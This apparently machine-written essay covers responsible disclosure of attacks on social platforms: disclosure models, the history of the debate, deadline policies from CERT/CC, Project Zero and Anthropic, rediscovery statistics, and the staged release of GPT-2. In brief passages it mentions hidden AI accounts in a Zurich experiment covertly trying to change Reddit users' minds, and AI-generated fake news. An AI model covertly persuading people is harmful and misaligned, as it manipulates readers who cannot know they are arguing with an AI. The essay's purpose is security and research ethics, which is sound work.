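# Responsible disclosure of research that demonstrates attacks on social platforms

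## Attacks on social platforms and the ways to disclose them

In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the database of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat. The database included 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), Wiz told Moltbook's team immediately, and the team secured the database within hours.

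Wiz had demonstrated a platform attack, which is a method that makes a social platform reveal, spread or permit what its rules or design should prevent. This definition is adapted from software security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Design decisions count as well as coding errors, so a method for faking a trend qualifies even if all the code runs as intended. Researchers have harvested account data from WhatsApp, documented faked trends on Twitter and, in a University of Zurich experiment, used hidden AI accounts to try to change Reddit users' minds.

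A researcher who demonstrates an attack on a social platform knows something that could help the platform fix the weakness or help someone else exploit it. Disclosure is the handling of that knowledge, which CERT/CC reduces to two questions: what to do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when. The people involved keep asking these questions until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

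### Four kinds of weakness

The simplest case is a software flaw in the service, such as Moltbook's open database. Another example is a fault in Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery, which attackers used to take over 20,225 accounts, as ThaiCERT reported in *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026). The platform's engineers can repair such a flaw, often within hours or days, because the faulty code runs on the company's servers. With ordinary software, somebody has to install the fix, so there is a delay between its release and its reaching users, called the patch gap. CERT/CC observes that providers of online services can usually get a fix to most customers quickly.

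A researcher can check a repair by running the attack again, but if it fails, the researcher and the platform may still disagree about why. In *I Found a Bug That Exposed Private Instagram Posts to Anyone*, Banga describes telling Meta in October 2025 that people who had not logged in could see private posts, and says Meta patched the flaw within 48 hours. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Meta called the problem not reproducible on 11 November and closed the report as "Not Applicable", adding that an unrelated change might have removed the issue. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by inspecting the code, because any patch stayed on Meta's servers.

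Someone can exploit a design weakness in ranking or trends while the software works as designed. For example, a trending list rewards a burst of posts, which anyone with enough accounts can produce. In a 2019 talk, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, used the industry's word "abuse" for this and defined it as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". Goerzen and Coleman report in *Hacking Security* that Stamos blamed abuse for the vast majority of the human harm that technology does. He drew a triangle with information security as its small tip and abuse as its broad base, though this was more a practitioner's sketch than a measurement.

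Only the platform can change how it ranks posts, and it may not want to. Goerzen and Coleman point out that platforms funded by advertising rank for engagement, and that companies generally do not pay their security researchers to question the business model. A redesign also affects every honest post, so it needs testing and would probably take months, whereas a flaw in the code might be fixed in hours. Afterwards, the researcher has no reliable way to tell whether the redesign worked, because the ranking rules are secret and change. If the attack fails once, the platform may have fixed the problem or the attempt may have been unlucky, and repeated attempts show more fake content to real users.

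Poor enforcement against fake accounts is a different problem, because the platform has a rule but fails to apply it. This failure allows astroturfing, in which one party fakes popular support with accounts it controls. The platform's trust-and-safety staff can remove reported accounts within hours, but the weakness remains because whoever made them can make more. Improvement can be measured only by the rate at which fake accounts get through and how long they last. The platform can estimate both from its login records, while outsiders mostly have only profiles. Wiz reported that 17,000 humans were behind Moltbook's supposedly autonomous agents, a number that visitors could hardly have worked out from the posts.

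Enforcement against forbidden content can also fail in many places at once. Goerzen and Coleman give the example of the gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, who broadcast the first seventeen minutes of his attack on Facebook in March 2019. Moderators, specialists and machine-learning systems all contributed to missing it, and there was no single fault to fix.

People's openness to persuasion cannot be patched. A covert account that argues well exploits its readers, and although the platform can label or remove the account, that is enforcement rather than a fix. Teachers and journalists can make people warier, but this takes years, and no test would show when the work was complete. Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019), in *Entanglements and Exploits*, argue that attackers on social media exploit technical and social systems that have grown together, and that older security frameworks, built around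 bounded information systems, cannot deal with such attacks. Delaying disclosure until there is a fix therefore makes sense only when a fix is possible.

One campaign may exploit several of these weaknesses together. In an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to shift what people believe or do, fake accounts might push a message into the trending topics, where it persuades real readers. A researcher who uncovers the operation can report the fake accounts and the ranking manipulation to the platform, but can report the readers' susceptibility only to the readers themselves.

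### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

Private disclosure means telling the party that can fix the weakness and publishing nothing. Attackers then can't learn the method from the researcher, which matters most when no fix is expected. But Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, warn that a company can ignore the report and leave the weakness for others to find and abuse. Nobody knows how well private disclosure has worked overall because, as CERT/CC notes in *Disclosure Choices*, undisclosed flaws are by definition out of public view. The practice is still common. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, most bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope) still let the company decide whether the details are ever published.

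Full disclosure means publishing every detail at once, without waiting for a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), argues for it on economic grounds. A flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the company that sold the software, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem and spends money on repairs only when the publicity gets bad enough. Secrecy would protect users if attackers could not find flaws by themselves, but Schneier thinks they plainly can. According to CERT/CC, supporters also say that full disclosure helps customers defend themselves and choose products more wisely, and lets other researchers check the finding. The drawback is that, for a period, attackers know the method and the weakness is still there.

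The argument that disclosure helps users defend themselves is weaker for social platforms. An administrator who read about a flaw in the 1990s could change the settings on the affected machine, but an Instagram user cannot reconfigure Instagram's servers and can at most post less or leave. Attacks that work by persuading people are the exception, because the readers themselves are the weak point and a public warning may be the only defence they get.

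In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to the platform and publish after it is fixed or a deadline passes, usually some weeks or months later in software. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it private, which is called an embargo. This gives the platform time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it, without letting the platform ignore the report indefinitely. Koch and colleagues describe this as the accepted standard in security research. Schneier also accepts it, but he argues that the threat of publication is almost as effective as publication itself, so the arrangement lasts only as long as researchers remain willing to publish in full.

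Researchers can decide how much to publish independently of when they publish. In what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, they tell users enough to protect themselves but withhold technical details, especially the proof of concept, which is a working demonstration that the attack is possible.

### The steps of a disclosure

Koch and colleagues describe the usual process. A researcher identifies a possible attack, tests it on a dummy or live system, and confirms that it works repeatedly. The researcher then finds out who is responsible for the system and sends them a report with enough detail to reproduce the result, following up if nobody answers. Finally, the researcher publishes the work, unless they have chosen to keep the matter private. CERT/CC also describes the company's steps, which are to validate the report, rank it against other work, and develop and deploy a remedy.

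A software flaw is easy to reproduce because the same steps give the same result. A trend is harder to reproduce because it depends on what else people are posting that hour, and persuasion is visible only as an average over many people. Researchers who study ranking from outside also face much the same obstacle that Koch and colleagues describe in privacy research. A researcher can watch an app send personal data to a company without learning whether the company stores it, and probing the company's servers for better evidence might do damage.

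A disclosure can stall because the researcher cannot identify the responsible party. Koch and colleagues list the supplier of a faulty component, the developer of the application, the store or other channel that distributes it, and public authorities. Meta is the responsible party for a flaw in Instagram's servers, but a weakness common to a whole class of systems may not have one. CERT/CC ran into this problem after warning that specially made inputs can fool any classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) trained by gradient descent, a basic method of machine learning. The people who devised gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable systems, and CERT/CC had no ready way to tell which products contained one. Platforms that rely on classifiers to catch fake accounts may well share such a weakness.

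Koch and colleagues observe that reporting a privacy violation to a regulator may lead to a fine for the developer, while telling the developer privately may spare it a fine that the law intended. The researcher becomes an enforcer or an activist, perhaps unwillingly.

### From mailing lists to coordination

In the early 1990s a person who found a flaw could report it to CERT, whose staff turned the report into a rather vague advisory, sometimes removing information. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability directly. It became a centre of the full-disclosure movement, as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*. Software companies tended to dismiss the flaws as theoretical, and hackers responded with working tools. In 1997 one of them extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, but Microsoft denied that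 there was any security flaw. The hackers' campaign went on for years, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority and Microsoft was hiring some of its former critics.

Besides pressure, the movement had an argument based on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. According to a 1999 article from the computing association USENIX, whatever one person finds, somebody else has probably found already. Even so, people on the lists had begun to give companies notice. In *Administrivia* (1999), Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One, advised members to give the vendor a week or two to respond before posting. A policy that circulated on the list in 2000 called for a first reply within five working days, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

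After Code Red, Nimda and other computer worms spread in 2001, Microsoft's Scott Culp criticized the publication of attack instructions. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) argued that all of these worms exploited flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp also argued that administrators did not need the instructions because they could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked. Culp's account is the best evidence in the early debate that publication helped attackers, although it cannot show how many of the worms would have been written without the published instructions.

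Culp also reported that fixes had existed for as much as a year but few people had installed them. The worms spread in the gap between a fix's release and its installation. For a flaw on a platform's own servers, that gap almost disappears once the engineers act, so publishing the details afterwards is safer. For attacks involving ranking, fake accounts or persuasion, the gap can last indefinitely, so Culp's warning applies more strongly to them than it did to Windows.

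Agreement on common rules came slowly. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a process in February 2002, but SecurityFocus, in *The Realities of Disclosure*, called its reception tepid. By 2007 Schneier described giving the company advance notice as normal procedure. People called this "responsible disclosure", but some objected to the name. Most vendors used it to mean telling only the vendor until the vendor released a patch, which made anyone who published sooner look irresponsible.

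Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), written by Katie Moussouris, proposed dropping the word "responsible" as too subjective. The drafters of an international standard had already removed it from their title. Microsoft also changed part of the policy, allowing the researcher and company to publish details before a patch was ready if attacks had begun, which outsiders can observe for themselves. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* objects instead that the term is vague. It treats getting a fix to users as the responsible goal, which telling the vendor may not achieve. Government agencies now write "coordinated", as in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Academics, including Koch and colleagues, still use "responsible disclosure" for a process with a deadline.

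### Information hazards

Culp complained about true information that did harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the several forms he describes apply to platform attacks. Specific data, such as a working script, can be hazardous. A bare idea can also be hazardous, because a capable reader who learns that something is possible may fill in the details. Drawing attention to a method can add risk even when the method is already public, because it can save an adversary with many options from having to search for the good ones.

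Withholding a proof of concept therefore deals with the hazardous data but leaves the other two hazards in place. That may be enough for a software flaw, but it does less for a demonstration that hidden accounts can sway a forum, because the idea is most of the method. Bostrom also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because they suggest that the idea is valuable. His typology does not establish how often such harms occur or how they compare with the benefits of publishing, so it cannot by itself show that a researcher should keep quiet.

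### Who has a stake

Users bear most of the harm and can do the least about it. The platform has to pay for the repair and is embarrassed by the flaw, so Schneier expects it to delay unless pressured. Researchers want to publish and get credit, and some companies have threatened them with legal action for trying. Attackers benefit from any details they learn before the flaw is fixed. People who don't use the platform also have an interest, since a faked trend can mislead those who read about it in the news.

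Researchers can easily forget that other platforms may share a weakness. A coding error in one company's database usually affects only that company, but several companies may rank posts in similar ways or use similar tools to detect fake accounts. If researchers report an attack to only one of them, the others learn of the weakness on the day of publication. Telling them all in advance would be fairer, but in CERT/CC's experience, a leak becomes more likely with each party added and each extension of the embargo.

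## How software security sets disclosure deadlines

Software researchers usually set an embargo's end date when they report the flaw. The vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) then knows how much time it has and what will happen if it does nothing. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises researchers and vendors to declare such policies openly, so that neither side surprises the other. CERT/CC also accepts reasons for publishing early, such as evidence that attacks have begun or a vendor's denial that the flaw exists.

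A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. The right length depends mostly on how fast vendors can fix flaws under pressure and how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime.

### Evidence that pressure speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so, and found that disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), calculated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

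The result held up against another public data set. Still, flaws were not disclosed at random, and whatever made a flaw public early might also have made its vendor hurry. The data are also about twenty years old, from a time when many vendors were still learning to handle reports of flaws.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, but coordinated disclosure relies mainly on the threat of publication. The best figures on the threat come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 under a 90-day deadline. Of the fixes that vendors made, 84% met the deadline, 10% came within a 14-day grace period, and 5% came later. The percentages slightly overstate how often vendors met the deadline, because they leave out eight flaws that were past their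 deadline and still had no fix. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, when only one fix missed the deadline.

Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a flaw and Microsoft took 83, which Schoen suspects is due to Microsoft's monthly update schedule. Facebook is counted only within a group of 39 vendors that fixed 55 flaws in an average of 44 days, so the figures are of almost no use for judging social platforms.

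Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Schoen also warns that the team's reports may get unusually fast responses, because vendors trust the reports and know that the team will publish. A graduate student reporting a flaw for the first time may get a slower response, even with the same deadline.

Vendors seem to respond less to gentler incentives. In 2020 Project Zero tried waiting until day 90 to publish even if the patch came early, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give users longer to install it. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long patches took to develop. In Schoen's later figures, the average fell from 67 days to 54 that year, but the team had reported fewer than half as many flaws as the year before, and a change in the products it examined could explain the drop. Pressure probably speeds up repairs, but neither Arora's data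 nor Project Zero's can show whether a 30-day deadline works better than a 90-day one.

### From 45 days to "Full X"

In October 2000, CERT/CC promised to publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period, but allows earlier or later disclosure for active attacks, especially serious or trivial threats, and flaws that require a change to an established standard.

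Under the "90+30" rule it followed from 2021, Project Zero gave vendors twice as long, 90 days, to produce a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, users had another 30 days to install the patch before the team published the details. Vendors had complained to Willis that technical details were coming out before most users had updated. Updating large corporate networks can take days or weeks, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion*. Willis considered going straight to 60+30 but thought it too abrupt.

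In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the vendor and product and giving the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis wanted to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap, the period in which one company has a fix but the companies that build on its software have not yet passed it on. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip supplier's code and not know that a fix is coming.

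The notice contained no technical details, and Willis described it as an alert rather than a blueprint for attackers. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He added that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. Willis conceded that the notice might bring only unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies. Most social platforms are probably such vendors.

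On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes a vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets the number at 90 immediately, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The new policy removes the grace period and the 30 days for installing a patch. Under the 90-day deadline, users have 80 days to update if the vendor patches on day 10, but only one day if it patches on day 89. Full X brings back the fixed deadline that Project Zero tried in 2020, but shortens it over time.

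Silvanovich's reason is that large language models now help attackers find flaws and work them out from patches. The time from patch to attack is so short that Silvanovich treats it as zero, while admitting that this is an imperfect model. If attackers can identify a flaw from its patch, withholding the written details for another month creates a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

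Three days later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would also shorten its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, instead of 90 for both, starting with reports that vendors receive in January 2027. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

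| Policy | In force from | Time before publication | Extra time after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | October 2000 | 45 days | None by default |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 2021 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, Full 30 | 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic | 1 January 2027 | 30 days if serious, 45 if not, 7 under attack | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

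Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves more room for judgement. It allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress, and a further seven days for one working on a flaw under attack. If nobody answers the first report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Project Zero's few remaining exceptions are for flaws that others have already made public, cases where the vendor asks for publication, and flaws under active attack, which follow a separate Google policy. Project Zero has also made rare exceptions for hardware, as with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

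### Whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much a flaw can hurt users but doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably leave a minor bug unfixed for longer, but attackers can find it just as easily.

Anthropic does not explain why it treats serious flaws differently, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. If two flaws are equally likely to be found, each day of delay exposes users to more harm from the worse one, and maintainers who can't fix everything at once should fix that one first. Arora and colleagues found that vendors already patch severe flaws faster, so a shorter deadline for those flaws is also easier to meet.

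The severity of a flaw does not by itself favour a shorter deadline, because a severe flaw does more damage both if an attacker finds it during the embargo and if the researcher publishes before the fix is ready. The need to prioritise repairs seems a better reason to shorten the deadline for severe flaws, especially for small projects that receive many reports at once.

Separate deadlines can also lead to disputes over severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. The difference between Anthropic's and Project Zero's policies may not matter much in practice, because Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity, and from January 2028 it will give vendors 30 days, as Anthropic does for serious flaws.

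### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Both organisations justify shorter deadlines by the growing risk of rediscovery. A simple formula gives a sense of how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose that on every day of the embargo there is the same small chance that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that at least one person has found it by time T is then

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

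where λ (lambda) is the rate of rediscovery. The term exp(−λT) is the chance that nobody has found it yet, which shrinks as the wait gets longer.

The most quoted estimate of the rate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It analyzes 207 exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and published about 5.7% of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. Setting P at 0.057 for one year gives a λ of about 0.059 per year. The chance of rediscovery is then 1.4% during a 90-day embargo and about 0.5% during a 30-day embargo. At this rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent rediscovery in about one case in a hundred.

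If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance of rediscovery would be 13.5% over 90 days, 9.2% over 60 and 4.7% over 30. The tenfold increase is illustrative, because Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no figure. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would then reduce the risk by almost nine percentage points, which is a much better reason to change a policy.

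But users get that benefit only if the vendor fixes the flaw by day 30. If the vendor still needs 60 days, publishing on day 30 lets everyone learn about the flaw, when before there was only a modest chance that one other person knew about it. Vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, so many would have missed a 30-day deadline at that speed. The case for 30 days therefore depends at least as much on vendors working faster as on the rate of rediscovery. Anthropic expects models to help with repairs too.

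RAND's 5.7% is also an unreliable starting point. Ablon measured a rate of 0.87% over 90 days, where the formula gives 1.4%, and 40% over 14 years, where it gives 56%. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, which counted losses from a changing stock of flaws and took the median across periods. Other people had less time to find a flaw that the group acquired late in a period.

A more serious problem is that the estimate covers only rediscoveries that became public. In CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*, Ablon acknowledged that the analysis could not count people who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Those people should be the main concern when setting an embargo. The blogger hboeck objected to the reliance on private data because companies may share it only when they expect to like the results.

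*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates using a different kind of record. It examined 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. These reports went to the vendor, and some came from its own staff and testing tools, so the rates don't directly measure what attackers find either.

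Their data also conflict with the assumption that flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, while a constant rate that produced 21.9% over a year would give only about 2% in the first month. People may find the same flaw at nearly the same time because they use similar tools or look at the same new code. If so, even a 30-day deadline comes too late for most rediscoveries, and the formula overstates the benefit of the shorter wait. However, some of the early clustering may appear only because later rediscoveries go unrecorded, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public.

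### A broken embargo in May 2026

A repair can also cause an embargo to fail. In late April 2026 the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that let someone with ordinary access to a machine take full control of it. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim reported both privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, and submitted patches to the mailing list where developers work on Linux networking. On 7 May Kim sent the details and a working exploit to a private list where Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for its users, coordinate their fixes. The distributions needed time to build and test their updates.

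The five-day embargo for this second stage lasted less than a day, because an unrelated outsider published the details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Code Mastery Centre's *Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026) says that the outsider had worked backwards from the public fix, and that no distribution had yet been able to ship a patch. Kim's timeline, which Sunspear copied to a forum, included an agreement that Kim would publish too if a third party published during the embargo. The distributions' maintainers agreed that it was time, and Kim released everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the rush to patch that followed. The next day, one of the two flaws still had no patch.

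A shorter deadline would not have helped here, because the fix was public before the embargo began. The problem was the delay between the public fix and an update that users could install. Such delays are common in open-source software. In Schoen's data on 75 browser flaws, developers took nine days on average to put a fix in the public code, and another 37 to release a version that contained it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the second step took 61 days. Firefox's developers shorten this delay by keeping security fixes out of the public code until closer to release.

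The episode supports Silvanovich's view that a patch can reveal a flaw almost immediately, at least to a capable reader. Some practitioners accept this but haven't given up on embargoes altogether. In *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, a message to a security mailing list on 13 May, Schaumann agreed that the usefulness of embargoes was "shrinking dramatically", but objected that a related kernel flaw was published immediately, seemingly to advertise an AI service that finds vulnerabilities.

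### Objections to short deadlines

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would put users at risk, because attackers would learn of flaws while vendors were still improving their repair processes. Silvanovich largely accepts this, which is why the deadline shrinks over more than a year. The argument against keeping 90 days is that attackers may find the flaw anyway, so vendors need to be able to act fast even without a researcher's deadline. Vendors can sometimes protect users before a patch is ready, for example by temporarily switching off the affected feature.

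They also feared that a strict deadline would distort their priorities. An engineer might fix a flaw reported by Project Zero because its deadline is close, and put off a worse one reported without a deadline. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that vendors were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT had not disclosed. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will respond by repairing everything faster. That may happen eventually, but it doesn't help users who are waiting for a more serious flaw to be fixed now.

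A deadline can also be too short to work. A vendor that knows it cannot finish in 30 days may not try, and accept that publication will come first. The gradual schedule is meant to prevent this too, by keeping the target difficult but realistic. Whether 30 days will be realistic for most vendors by 2028 depends on how quickly their tools and habits improve, which can only be guessed.

Open-source maintainers often have little money or staff, so the number of reports they receive may matter more than the deadline on each. Anthropic acknowledges this pressure and promises to include guidance and, where possible, a proposed patch with each report. It also promises to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and to offer some maintainers free scanning and access to its models. Its 30- and 45-day limits do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and it will negotiate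 longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changing an internet standard to fix.

Anthropic's own backlog suggests that the maintainers are at least partly right. Anthropic has not yet disclosed serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, which was its old deadline, and it is giving their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The backlog could mean that maintainers had too little time, or that they saw no penalty for being late. A shorter deadline would help only in the second case.

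In an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway argues that AI is finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Hathaway calls for large investments in automated repair and for governments and vendors to coordinate their patching. This seems right, if incomplete. A deadline can make a vendor spend more of its capacity on repairs, but a two-person project has little capacity to redirect.

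### How the rules apply to social platforms

A software flaw on a platform's own servers fits these rules best. Users don't have to install the repair, and outsiders usually can't see it, so they can't work backwards from it to the flaw, as someone did from Kim's. An update to the platform's phone app could give them a chance, however. There is little reason to wait another 30 days after the repair, and 30 days beforehand should usually be enough, since Moltbook's team secured its database within hours.

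Confirming that a flaw has been fixed can be difficult. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor before they agreed that a fix was complete, and Silvanovich says this is especially difficult for code that vendors neither ship to users nor make public. A fixed publication date avoids the need for agreement. Banga and Meta could dispute what had happened to the Instagram flaw, but the end of a 90-day deadline would have been hard to dispute. The estimates of rediscovery are less useful for platforms because they come mostly from software that people can analyze on their own machines, while outsiders can only probe a platform's servers.

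A platform may well be unable to fix a weakness in its ranking or trends system within 30 or even 90 days if the fix requires a redesign. The nearest equivalent in software is a flaw in a technical standard, for which both CERT/CC and Anthropic allow a different timetable. But people who sell fake popularity may already be using the method, and active attacks are normally a reason to publish sooner. A researcher could do much as Project Zero did in July 2025, announcing early that a weakness exists and agreeing on a later date for the details. The announcement would have to be vague, since even a short description may be enough for others to copy the method. If several platforms share the weakness, Anthropic's rule for flaws that affect many projects would also apply, and the researcher would try to warn every affected platform before publishing.

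Poor enforcement is never completely fixed, so an embargo "until it is fixed" could last for ever. At RAND's rate, the formula gives an even chance of rediscovery after about 12 years, and at the illustrative tenfold rate, after about 14 months. Methods for making fake accounts probably spread much faster, because many people earn money by looking for them. A deadline can still work if the researcher ties it to something the platform can finish, such as removing a reported network of accounts. Removal takes days, so a 90-day wait would mostly delay the news that the platform's checks can be beaten.

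Few of the assumptions behind software disclosure deadlines hold for people's openness to persuasion, because nobody can fix it, however soon the research will be published. A few days' notice might let the platform remove the covert accounts and contact the people who argued with them, but a longer embargo would only delay the warning to readers.

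## What AI laboratories and researchers have held back

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the vendor has a fix. AI researchers have sometimes withheld work whose risks nobody could patch, such as a program that writes believable fake news, to give other people time to prepare. This kind of delay is harder to plan because no fix marks its end.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing the model in steps and watching for misuse between them. The smallest version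 had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that delaying the release of the larger versions of its text-generating model would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. Four research groups got early access to the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through an interface that generated text for them. Two of the groups studied questions that matter for social platforms.

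At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. They gave it the opening of a real New York Times article, let it write the rest, and picked the three or four most readable results out of every 20. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real Times articles. A follow-up study replaced the human selection with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, and mostly improved the best stories rather than the average one. Even readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

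By this measure, what OpenAI had released by August already posed most of the danger, so withholding the rest for three more months protected readers from only a small further gain in credibility.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly learned to produce text that consistently matched each ideology and its style. This showed that extremists could misuse GPT-2, though not that any had done so.

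OpenAI also monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse there, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, which fits Bostrom's point that drawing attention to a method can itself be a hazard. The forum users seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but skilled groups, such as those working for states, are much harder to monitor. The monitoring is therefore very weak evidence about such groups, though it is decent evidence about amateurs.

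While OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, students were rebuilding it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. Anyone could then get something like the withheld model, six months after OpenAI had announced it and three months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI had largely been unable to find out how far such efforts had progressed, because research groups tend to keep unpublished work private.

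### Grover

Zellers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that releasing a fake news generator could help the defence. Their model, Grover, both writes fake news and detects it. Trained on 5,000 examples of Grover's writing and unlimited real news, the best existing detectors told real from fake with 73% accuracy, while the largest version of Grover reached 92%. They concluded that the best generators of machine-written disinformation are also the best detectors of it, so withholding them would deprive defenders of their best tool. They were still cautious, giving researchers early access and releasing Grover in steps.

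Solaiman and colleagues saw benefits in this but replied that a released generator also enables misuse, and that the defences can fail. At 92% accuracy, a detector gets about one article in twelve wrong. They also found evidence against the claim that a generator makes the best detector. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text. The detector recognised the largest GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat detectors of the same capacity built from GPT-2.

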